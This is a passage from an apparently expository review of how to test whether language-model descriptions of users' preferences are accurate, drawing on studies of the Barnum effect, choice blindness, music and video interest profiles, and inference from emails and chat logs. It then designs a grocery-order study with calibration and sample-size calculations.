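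### Reasons that shoppers gave as they acted

Neither study asked users why they had done something. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked people as they shopped. A browser extension recorded 51 Amazon customers for up to four weeks and, at random moments, opened a pop-up with a question such as "Why did you decide to add this product to your cart?" The dataset contains 604 answers alongside 28,904 actions.

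Asking people immediately gives them less time to forget, but their answers can still be wrong, as they were when shoppers in the stocking experiment explained their choices on the spot. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that researchers can't look inside a person to verify that a reported strategy affected their behaviour. Still, a shopper knows things that no log contains, such as whose birthday is coming up.

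Wang and colleagues tested whether shoppers' earlier reasons helped models predict the shoppers' next actions. With the reasons, GPT-4.1's score for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase rose from 51 to 58 out of 100. The other three models' scores changed by less than a point. These results may understate the value of people's reasons, because the data used for these tests had only 207 reasons for 5,856 actions. The main scores measure how well models predicted actions, not how closely their reasons matched the shoppers' own.

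Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment with OPeRA's shoppers, and training with reasons again improved predictions, from 32.04% to 35.14%. But they note that they haven't checked their model-written reasons against authentic ones.

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) directly compares people's own reasons for their reactions to product ideas with reasons simulated by a language model. The researchers turned people's explanations into a list of factors that counted for or against a product, and used the factors to predict responses. The predictions were best with people's own reasons, and often got worse when simulated reasons replaced them.

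One person counted a product's plant-based ingredients against it, doubting that they would provide enough protection. In a simulated reason, the model may instead count them in the product's favour, because the product description presents them as an advantage. That reason would be plausible for someone who liked the product. The comparison may put the simulated reasons at some disadvantage, since the formula for turning reasons into predictions came from human ones.

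People also tend to give more specific reasons than models do. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), people comparing designs often pointed to particular differences, such as whether an element was on the left or the right, and described how the designs made them feel, while models often appealed to general ideas such as clarity. "Prefers clear designs" is hard to dispute, but it fits almost any choice, because whichever design a person picks can be called the clearer one.

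### Checks that do not need the user

A developer can test for unsupported explanations without contacting the user by changing the log and running the model again. These tests mostly measure whether a description depends on the log, so a false description such as "loves golf" can still pass.

Removing evidence from the log tests whether a model's description depends on it. The simplest version removes the whole log. *Know It, Act on It* asked four models 1,000 questions about its invented users' preferences without showing them any conversations, and each model got fewer than 3% right, so high scores on that test can't come from general assumptions about people. A more precise version is to ask the model which events support a claim, delete those events, and ask for a new description. If the new description still includes "is learning French" after the only French request is deleted, the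 claim wasn't based on that request.

This check can give a false alarm when the log has plenty of other evidence. Deleting one of 200 plays of an album shouldn't change a listener's description, so the developer needs to delete all similar events together. The check also misses overgeneralisations. If "is learning French" disappears when the developer deletes a translation request, the claim depended on that request, but one request is poor evidence for it.

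A developer can test whether an explanation depends on a user's choices by reversing them, such as by turning a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, and running the model again. The AlignXplore test reversed every choice in the user's history, but a developer can also reverse only the choices that the explanation cites. If the model still writes "likes detailed answers", it is relying on what most people like or on the topic, not on what this user chose. The test misses an unsupported explanation such as "likes long flights", because it changes to "likes short flights" when the choices are reversed. Reversal can also create unlikely users, such as one who consistently prefers wrong answers to right ones, and a model may be right to describe such a user with less confidence.

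One check is to swap in another person's log. If a description of Ana fits Ben's log about as well as hers, it is probably too vague to be useful. In the study of product ideas, researchers used a version of this check by shuffling people's reasons among different people and products. Decoy descriptions apply the same principle, with real users as the judges. Ben should resemble Ana in obvious ways, such as age and occupation, or a stereotype could tell them apart. Even then, the check can't catch a description that is specific but wrong. The mistaken description "loves golf" fits the parent's photos far better than those of a neighbour who never goes to the course. The check can also reject a true description when two people have the same taste.

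A developer can scramble the choices by keeping every pair of options but picking at random which one the user "chose". The new log contains no preference, so the model should usually answer that there isn't enough evidence. A model that confidently describes the user anyway will probably do the same when a real log contains little information.

Some scrambled logs will contain a pattern by chance. With four choices between a short and a long answer, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the coin picks the same length every time. If the answers also differ in nine other unrelated ways, the chance that at least one of the ten features matches all four choices is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. A developer should therefore scramble many logs and compare how often the model finds a preference in them and in the real ones. This comparison measures how readily the model explains noise, but not whether it has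 interpreted a real pattern correctly.

The developer can ask the model for several explanations of the same log, and for a choice that those explanations would predict differently. The developer can also ask it to explain the opposite choice, as Balepur and colleagues did with their personas for rejected answers. If both explanations are equally convincing, neither deserves much confidence without further evidence.

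Asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), models stood in for members of the public in an experiment on affordable housing. Asking them to give a reason before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices that the researchers focused on. It is therefore safer to save the original description before requesting the rivals in a separate conversation.

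A model can also generate implausible alternative explanations or miss the true one. For the golf photos, it might produce "enjoys being outdoors" and "likes to keep fit", which are both wrong. But its list might also include the explanation that the user goes to the golf course with someone who plays. The developer could then check whether the same boy appears in most of the photos and whether the visits stop when he is away.

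## What users say about descriptions of themselves

"Loves golf" would pass most checks that change the log and rerun the model, but the parent could correct it in one sentence. Outside annotators couldn't, because they can only judge whether a log supports a claim. Showing people their own descriptions and counting how many claims they accept would draw on what they know about themselves, but people also accept descriptions that contain nothing specific to them. Psychologists call this method *personal validation* and have had doubts about it since at least the 1940s.

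### One personality sketch for 39 students

The best-known demonstration is Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer had his 39 introductory psychology students fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

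Before learning about the trick, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their personality. The average was 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average marked 10.2 of them (78%) as true. All but one agreed that they were critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

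The students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but rated the questionnaire 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of individual statements, which is a reason to distrust a single thumbs-up for a whole profile.

In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later research, Dickson and Kelly (1985) argue that people accept many such statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with, rather than because people are gullible. The students who called themselves self-critical were probably right, but they were wrong to think that the questionnaire had revealed something about them.

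Forer's experiment also had no genuine sketches, so it can't show whether students would have preferred those. Dickson and Kelly describe a study that gave students generic feedback, their real results from a personality test, and the same results reversed. The students rated the generic feedback as the most accurate but the least individual. A description can therefore be rated accurate by avoiding anything specific. In another study, senior and graduate students could reliably tell their real results from the reversed ones. Younger students couldn't in one small experiment but could in a second.

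The review also found that people accept a description more readily if it is flattering, or if someone tells them it is specifically about them. A summary on a user's own profile page always has this second advantage. The effect of flattery is harder to interpret, because making a statement more favourable can also make it true of more people.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People may also agree with a specific false claim about themselves. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

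Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% remained undetected even after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants' explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

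The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams and picked a favourite. The experimenter then secretly turned over a double-ended jar, gave them the other jam and asked them to explain their choice.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people often notice the swap and don't mention it. They ran two computer experiments with 64 participants in total, swapping the picture in 8 of 30 trials and measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. Participants also failed to report swaps they had detected, perhaps because they were reluctant to challenge the experimenter or assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

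Johansson had anticipated this objection, telling the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards showed participants weren't just afraid to say that something odd was going on. Wider pupils could also mean only that a picture seemed unfamiliar, not that the person realised it was the wrong one. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps they hadn't reported. That experiment also asked people which photograph they thought had received a higher rating in a competition, not which one they liked.

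Grassi and colleagues give reason to doubt that the participants in 2005 were really fooled 87% of the time, but their explanation is also a reason to trust user feedback less. If participants were fooled, people can sincerely agree with a false claim, and if they noticed but kept quiet, silence doesn't show agreement. Either way, a company shouldn't treat an uncorrected line on a memory page as confirmed.

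This effect is also easy to produce when people choose between two strangers' faces, because many may form the preference on the spot and have little reason to defend it. Grassi and colleagues found that it depended strongly on how different the pictures were. A committed vegetarian would be much more likely to object to being described as someone who "loves steak".

### Other people's music profiles

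One way to find out how readily people accept any description is to show them some that belong to somebody else. Researchers at the music service Deezer did this with *decoy descriptions*. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had 64 employees, aged 22 to 48, rate descriptions of musical taste during working hours:

1. For each employee, the researchers took the 15 artists that the employee had played most over the previous 30, 90, 180 or 365 days, and the track by each artist that the employee had played most.
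2. Three language models, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a profile from each of the four lists. This made 12 profiles per person.
3. The researchers added five profiles of other users and put all 17 in random order.
4. For each profile, the participant answered "How well does the following description match your music taste?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers scored each genuine profile by subtracting the participant's median rating of the decoys from their rating of the profile. If someone rated a genuine profile 6 and the decoys 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the score was 3. This corrects for people who give everything a high rating.

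Participants rated their own profiles higher than the decoys. Sguerra and colleagues show the difference in a chart but don't state its size, so the study is better evidence that the profiles contained personal information than of how much. The decoys may also have been easy to spot, because 12 of the 17 profiles described the same person. Someone who had read several mentions of salsa could guess that the profile about death metal was a decoy.

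The model had a statistically significant effect on the scores, but the time period did not. Llama's profiles scored highest. They were also the longest, at about 640 characters compared with 400 for Gemini's, and often named artists even though the prompt discouraged it. Some participants liked seeing the names, so the ratings may partly reflect how easily participants recognised their listening history rather than how well the model had interpreted it.

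One participant's history included eight plays of "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)", but neither Llama's nor Gemini's profile raised the possibility that the music was for a dog. Llama's mentioned an interest in "calming and atmospheric soundscapes", and Gemini's suggested that the listener used some music for relaxation or as background. The participant rated Gemini's profile 7 and Llama's 4, perhaps for reasons unrelated to this music.

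Profiles with more rap received lower scores for all three models, while those with more metal received higher ones. Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for each listener's usual genres, age and breadth of taste, in case metal fans' tastes are simply easier to describe, and both effects remained. They could not determine whether the models or the information about the tracks caused these effects, and they note that the sample was small.

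People with narrow tastes also gave higher scores. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that 15 tracks represent narrow tastes better than broad ones, but the decoys could produce the same result. A listener who plays only metal will probably dislike a random colleague's profile, while someone with broad tastes will find something in it to agree with. The metal listener's score would then be higher even if both listeners' own profiles were equally good.

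The researchers also checked whether the profiles people liked led to better recommendations. They trained a system to match profiles to tracks, had it rank ten tracks the user had played among 1,000 they hadn't, and counted how many of the ten appeared at the top. For Llama and Gemini, higher ratings went with slightly better recommendations, but DeepSeek's profiles didn't show this consistently. Longer listening periods generally improved recommendations for Gemini and DeepSeek but had little effect on ratings. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender. This would avoid a compromise, but users could then correct a profile that had no influence on what they heard.

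### Whether a label fits and whether the user wants more

Google researchers ran a much larger survey on a commercial video platform, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*. They grouped the recent viewing of thousands of American users by topic, and a language model wrote a label for each group. Each participant saw three videos from one group. If they remembered watching them, they saw the label and answered two questions:

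- "How closely does [Interest Label] summarize the topic of these videos?" More than 80% answered "very closely" or "extremely closely".
- "How interested are you in seeing more videos about [Interest Label]?" Here, 71% expressed strong interest.

The question about the videos' topic tests whether the label fits part of the log, so anyone who had seen the videos could answer it. Only the user can say whether they want more videos like these. If the videos were all golf lessons that a parent had watched to help their son, the label "golf lessons" would fit them very well but would poorly describe what the parent wanted to watch next.

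The percentages imply that at least 9% of participants thought the label fitted well but weren't strongly interested in more videos on the topic. The true figure could be higher, because some people may have wanted more even though the label didn't fit the videos they had watched.

The survey didn't ask people about labels from other users' histories, so the researchers can't tell how much of the 71% reflects individual interests. A label such as "easy dinner recipes" might interest most people on the platform. A second survey compared the new labels with topics from an existing database, and 57% of participants preferred the new labels while 20% rated the two equally. This is good evidence that the new method produces better labels, but both kinds of label described the same user, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels fit that user better than they fit other people.

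Asking only people who remembered the videos makes sense for the question about topics, but it also removes some of the most misleading parts of a log, such as videos that someone else watched on the account or that played after the user fell asleep. The 71% may therefore be too high for interests inferred from entire histories. Participants also saw only one label, so they could not point out missing interests, which Wang and colleagues list among the main reasons for dissatisfaction, along with outdated interests and interests inferred from occasional viewing.

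### Inferences from emails and computer screens

A music profile covers a small part of someone's life. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that infers much more, called a general user model (GUM). It reads whatever appears on a person's computer and writes statements about that person, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. When new evidence arrives, it retrieves related statements and revises them if necessary.

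In the main test, 18 people each let the system read their last 200 emails, then judged 30 statements, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They accepted 76% of the full system's statements, and every statement with a confidence of 10. But they accepted 74% of the statements from a version that couldn't retrieve or revise, and 73% from one that could revise but not retrieve. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone is too easy a test, since a system could pass by writing that the user is using a computer.

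Participants did notice a difference when they compared the versions directly. The full system won 62% of its comparisons, while the others won 46% and 42%. Direct comparisons can therefore reveal differences in quality that true-or-false judgments miss.

To measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out to be right, Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score:

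Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 if the participant accepted the statement and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better. A statement made with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the total if the participant accepted it and 0.64 if they didn't. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version that could revise but not retrieve.

The paper describes this result as well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. That system would have needed to know the overall acceptance rate in advance, but not which statements were more likely to be true. The researchers then ran a five-day study in which the paper's system read screenshots from five people's computers. The participants accepted 79% of the statements, and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25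 from giving every statement a confidence of 50%.

Most of the error in both studies came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence and may be easy to correct. But the five people knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so they may have judged the system generously.

The accepted statements ranged from specific ones, such as "Annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu", to ones that are true of most adults, such as "Aware of the risks associated with investing". One participant in the screenshot study said they felt "so validated" by a statement that they might be stressed by unread emails, which is general enough to belong in Forer's sketch. A participant in the email study recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs.

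### Inferences from ChatGPT histories

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted the same system to read ChatGPT conversations. Eighteen regular users explored what it had inferred about them and could see the messages behind each inference. Each person then rated about 12 inferences on several five-point scales, for 215 ratings in total. They gave 77% of the inferences at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

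This figure doesn't measure the system's overall accuracy. It covers only about 3% of the 7,395 inferences the system produced. Participants chose half of that sample because those inferences stood out, and the system selected the other half as sensitive.

The participants also rated how useful each inference about them would be to the system. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they rated 23 low for usefulness. One participant agreed with an inference about her planning habits but couldn't see why it would be useful to ChatGPT. Others were uncomfortable with accurate inferences about sensitive matters, such as gender identity or unpublished research.

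Users were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences averaged 1.74 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. A user might delete "has trouble sleeping" because it is false or because it is true but private, so companies should be careful about treating deletions as corrections.

Neither this study nor the one on emails used decoys from other people. Their participants accepted 76% and 77% of the inferences, while Forer's students accepted 78% of the statements in a sketch that wasn't based on them. The new systems may still be more informative than an astrology book. Forer chose statements that would fit almost everyone, whereas a stranger would probably reject "conducting research on health and behaviour interventions". But an acceptance rate can't distinguish a system that makes specific, mostly correct claims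 from one that makes vague claims nobody would dispute.

### What users know and how to ask them

The best argument for asking users is that they know facts missing from the log. A participant in the ChatGPT study had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed ideas for an acting class, and the system inferred a lasting interest in acting. A Deezer employee loved Carioca funk, a Brazilian genre, but rarely played it because they didn't know how to find good tracks, so analyzing their listening history would not have revealed that preference.

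Users accept negative descriptions as well as compliments. In the screenshot study, participants confirmed that they were struggling to fix bugs or unhappy with their job. But users sometimes don't know enough to judge a description. One Deezer employee couldn't judge the profiles that mentioned artists' countries, because they didn't know where all the artists came from.

The most direct protection against vagueness is to mix in decoys, which are claims written about other people. If users accept 77% of the claims written about them and 70% of the decoys, most of their agreement has little to do with them as individuals. If they accept only 30% of the decoys, the descriptions are much more informative. As with swapped logs, the decoys should come from similar people. It also helps to have users judge one claim at a time, and to ask separately whether a claim is true and whether it distinguishes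 them from other people.

Tests with decoys still can't detect a description that is specific but wrong, such as "loves golf". A harder test would show the parent both that description and another that fits the photos equally well, such as "goes to the golf course to spend time with their son".

Researchers can reduce the effect of flattery by matching the decoys in tone or by wording the same claim in different ways. For example, the email system concluded that one person who ordered food deliveries valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. That person might have been less willing to accept "pays extra to avoid cooking", although the evidence for it is much the same. Agreement that depends heavily on the wording is weak evidence for the claim.

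Suggestion is harder to deal with, because a description can change how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as high or low in dominance. Those told they were dominant later rated themselves as more dominant on a personality questionnaire. One participant in the ChatGPT study said the system had revealed patterns in their chat logs that they hadn't noticed. The patterns may have been real, or the participant may have adopted a plausible story that the system offered.

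Asking users about their preferences before they see any description avoids this problem, as Qiu and colleagues did with their travellers. But people will leave out preferences that don't come to mind. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking about specific situations and saving the answers to compare with the description later. When users do see the description, telling them that some of the claims are about other people gives them permission to disagree, which participants in choice-blindness experiments usually don't have.

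How reliably users can answer also depends on what they have to judge. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment didn't know why they preferred the pair on the right, but they could surely have said whether they were shopping for themselves. Similarly, the parent can reliably say who else was at the golf course, but will find it harder to say whether they would enjoy a round alone, unless they have tried it.

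## Designing a test of recovery

A description of a user's preferences can predict their choices and still be false, and users will agree with a description that is vague. A study that combines several tests is more convincing, because a description that passes one test by luck or vagueness will often fail another. The study outlined here is for a model that reads grocery orders and describes what each shopper prefers, but most of the design would also work for chat logs.

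Suppose a shopper, Maya, mostly orders large packs of rice, pasta and washing powder, and the model infers that she prefers low prices. But large packs usually cost less per kilogram, so her orders would look much the same if she didn't care about price and only wanted to shop less often.

### Deciding what to test

The researchers first have to decide which kind of preference to test. This study tests what people choose for their own household when they are paying, and records what they say they prefer as a separate result.

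The researchers should publish this decision, their main measure and the number of participants before they collect any data. Otherwise, with dozens of shoppers and hundreds of claims, they could find some subset on which the model did well. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) preregistered their hypotheses for two experiments in which people corrected a model's inferences about them.

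### Making the model commit

Each shopper shares a year of orders. The model reads the first nine months, and the researchers keep the last three for testing. Splitting the orders at random would give away answers. If Maya bought burgers and buns for a party, the model might see the buns and be tested on the burgers. The researchers should score repeat purchases separately, since a model can predict the next bag of the same rice without knowing why Maya buys it.

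For each shopper, the model then writes up to five claims. Each claim has four parts:

- **What the shopper prefers, and when.** "When buying staples for home, prefers the lowest price per kilogram" is specific enough to be wrong, unlike "appreciates good value".
- **A confidence.** The model gives this claim a 90% chance of being right.
- **A rival explanation.** Maya may prefer large packs because she wants to shop less often.
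- **A choice that would tell them apart.** The model describes two products between which the explanations predict different choices.

Shaikh and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its internal probabilities, which tended to be too high. Their system also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date, since "is eating ice cream" expires sooner than "is a PhD student". The grocery study needs claims that should last for at least a couple of months, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell a wrong claim from one that had expired.

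A model that picks its own claims can stick to easy ones, so the researchers also ask it a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about every shopper, such as whether they prefer organic vegetables. The model may answer "I don't know", but the researchers shouldn't drop those questions from the score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, warns that dropping refusals would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. It scores a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer with 25% confidence, which would become 50% for a yes-or-no question.

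The model's main claim could also look good only because the model proposed a weak rival explanation. To prevent this, the researchers check that both explanations fit the first nine months about equally well, and they ask a second model or a person for other rivals. They can also alter the log at this stage to find claims that don't depend on it. They then save the claims and make no more changes.

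### Choices on which the explanations disagree

The researchers now ask Maya to choose between products, such as a 1 kg bag of rice for £1.40 and a 5 kg bag of the same rice for £8.00. Unusually, the small bag is cheaper per kilogram, so the hypothesis "prefers low prices" predicts that she will take it, while "wants to shop less often" predicts that she will take the large one.

Maya could make any one separating choice for an irrelevant reason, such as a full cupboard, so she makes three for each claim, with different products. The researchers don't tell her what the model wrote, and they vary which option comes first. They mix in ordinary choices for which both explanations predict the same answer, to check that she is paying attention. They also deliver one of the products she picks, so that her choices have consequences.

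If Maya chose the small bag three times, that would rule out the explanation that she buys large packs to save trips. It wouldn't prove that she cares about price, because she might have a tiny kitchen. If her choices fit neither explanation, the researchers need a third one.

From a chat log, the model might infer that a user prefers short answers. A rival hypothesis is that the user wants short answers only to factual questions. To distinguish between these, the researchers could offer the user a short and a long explanation of something the user is trying to learn.

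### Asking for people's views separately

A few days later, the researchers ask Maya an open question about what matters to her when she buys food. They then ask about facts that the log leaves out, such as who else eats the rice and who pays for it. After she has answered, they show her the model's claims, mixed with the rivals and with decoys written about similar shoppers.

The order of the open questions and the choices matters, because participants may try to seem consistent. People who have just chosen the cheap rice may say that price matters, or they may choose it because they have just said so. Half of the participants should therefore answer the open questions before making their choices and the other half afterwards, so that the researchers can compare the two groups.

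Good evidence supports keeping statements and choices apart. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each interview and predicted how that person would answer surveys and play games for real money. In a revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interviews and survey answers greatly improved predictions of people's other survey answers, but not of how much money they would share or contribute in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for the games was 0.29 with this information and 0.27 with only demographic facts.

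Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. The model may also be bad at predicting how people play games, since all its versions gave less than real people did in two of them. Either way, a study that tested only whether the model's answers matched people's statements would have missed the problem.

### How often people agree with themselves

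About a month later, Maya faces some of the same choices again. If she picks a different option the second time, getting one of the two wrong is hardly a flaw in the model. The rate at which people pick the same option both times is often called the *self-consistency ceiling*.

Park and colleagues made this idea popular. Their participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81% of the time. The original simulation, which used GPT-4o, matched people's first answers 69% of the time. For each person, the researchers divided the simulation's match rate by the person's own consistency, and they reported an average of 0.85. Later work, including *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), repeats this number.

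Simple division is too generous, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model predicts 68% of shoppers' choices between two products, and shoppers repeat themselves 80% of the time. Division gives 68/80 = 0.85. But a coin flip would score 50/80, or about 0.63, without any information about anyone. Subtracting chance from both numbers fixes this:

(68 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.60

By this measure, the coin flip scores 0 and the model has covered 60% of the distance between guessing and the shoppers' own consistency.

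Random guessing is still an easy baseline to beat, since many people give the same answers. The revised paper provides a harder one, a simulation given only a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that simulation's score and people's own consistency each version closes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Distance covered |
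|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 47% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The interview raises the model's score only about halfway from what it gets with a demographic sketch to the person's own consistency, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean the interview gives the model nearly all the relevant information. Some of that gain is easy to get, because the answers to about one question in ten appear directly in the interviews.

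"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can predict people's choices more reliably than people repeat them. Suppose Maya has a favourite in every pair of products and picks it 89% of the time. If her choices on the two occasions are independent, she picks the favourite twice with probability 0.89² and the other product twice with probability 0.11². She therefore repeats her choice about 80% of the time, but a model that always predicts her favourite is right 89% of the time.

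If she instead has a firm preference on 60% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, she again repeats herself 80% of the time, but now no model can get more than 80% right. So if we know only that shoppers repeat themselves 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy lies between 80% and 89%. The score of 0.60 could then be as low as 0.46.

Something similar happens when the standard is agreement among different people. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a case in which models scored 67% and people 57%. It also warns that when the right answers are very uncertain, a test may fail to distinguish an expert from a novice. A choice that shoppers repeat barely more than half the time is of little use for testing a description.

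Memory can make people look more consistent than they are. For 131 of the survey questions, Park and colleagues compared their participants with people who had answered a national survey several times, two years apart. Their participants' two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.81, while the estimated reliability of the same questions in the national survey, adjusted for real changes of opinion, was 0.73. The researchers think that some participants remembered their first answers, or that the online format made a difference. In the grocery study, this problem can be reduced by running the second test a month later, with different brands but the same trade-off between price and size.

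The consistency of people's answers also varies between groups. The simulations were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with very low incomes, and these groups' own answers changed the most. If a model describes one group of shoppers badly, researchers should therefore check how consistent that group's answers are before blaming the model.

### Simple methods to beat

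A good score means little until the researchers know what a much simpler method would achieve. They can have the same judge model predict every choice from different information:

- what most shoppers choose
- the raw orders, without a description
- another shopper's description
- Maya's description

If Maya's description does no better than the popular choice, it contains little useful information about her as an individual. Park and colleagues have a good way to check this. They ran a generic simulation with no information about the person and compared how often their other simulations agreed with it and with the real participant. Simulations given demographic facts agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Those given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so the model had learned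 about individuals.

A person's own summary isn't necessarily a strong baseline. When participants wrote a short paragraph about themselves, simulations based on those paragraphs were right 59.7% of the time, slightly less often than simulations based on demographic facts. A paragraph about someone's background and personality probably leaves out most of what a survey asks, so this result doesn't show that people are wrong about themselves.

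The comparison with the raw orders shows whether writing a description loses information. The loss can be small: turning the two-hour interviews into bullet points reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A written description can also help a model use the information it has. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* compared written rules, learned by questioning simulated users, with a list of solved examples. On one set of household tasks, accuracy was 83.3% with the rules and 82.8% with the examples. On another, it was 67.1% with the rules and 27.4% with the examples. The rules and examples came from different evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, but it shows why one dataset isn't enough.

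### Scoring the model's confidence

The researchers also want to know whether Maya's description is more reliable where the model is more confident. They count a claim as right if she picks the option it predicts in at least two of her three separating choices. Suppose the results for three of her claims are:

| Claim | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the lowest price per kilogram | 0.9 | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
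| Avoids ready meals | 0.7 | Wrong | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Prefers unscented cleaning products | 0.6 | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The Brier score, the average of these errors, is 0.66/3 = 0.22. A model that gave all three claims a confidence of 67%, the share that turned out to be right, would also have scored 0.22, so using different confidences did almost nothing to improve the score.

The Brier score is useful because overstating confidence makes a model's expected score worse. If a claim has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score for this reason.

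A model can be well calibrated while knowing little about any individual. The probabilities from the demographic simulation by Park and colleagues were almost perfectly calibrated, but they reduced the Brier score by only 3% compared with simply predicting each answer's frequency among all participants. With interviews and survey answers, the reduction was 28%. The grocery study should report the same comparison. It should also pool the claims about all shoppers, because three claims are far too few to judge a model when even a shopper who chooses at random will confirm each one half the time.

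### How many shoppers the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect whether shoppers follow the model's claim over its rival 60% of the time, when 50% would mean that the model can't tell which is right. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent choices they need is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

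The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting 55% would take about 780 choices, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Each shopper provides 15 choices, three for each of five claims. Thirteen shoppers would be enough if these choices were independent, but choices by the same person aren't. If the model has inferred Maya's preferences incorrectly, it may get most of her choices wrong. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person. The correlation ρ is 0 if one person's choices are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they all turn out the same way.

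The study needs about 466 choices from 32 shoppers if ρ is 0.1, and about 1,009 choices from 68 shoppers if ρ is 0.3. A small pilot can estimate ρ. Recruiting more shoppers generally helps more than asking each one more questions.

A result of 60% would still be modest. If one of the two explanations is always right and shoppers follow their real preference 89% of the time, a 60% result would mean that the model had put the right explanation first for about 63% of the claims.

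### Whether corrections improve predictions

At the end of the study, Maya can edit her description. The researchers then test how well the original and edited versions predict choices she makes afterwards. If her edits are accurate and relevant, the edited version should usually predict better.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a similar idea with films and moral dilemmas. A language model listed reasons for choosing one option over another and condensed them into ten qualities, such as a film's emotional depth or the intensity of its action. About 450 people in each experiment made 20 choices, and the researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each person valued each quality.

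A model limited to these ten qualities predicted choices 8.1 percentage points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than a model limited to ten random combinations of features.

Some participants also saw three of the model's inferences after every choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each inference, while another could change its strength on a five-level scale. Afterwards, participants compared a summary that used their corrections with one that didn't. Positive ratings below mean participants preferred the corrected summary.

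| Type of correction | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films | Rating of summary, dilemmas | Rating of summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
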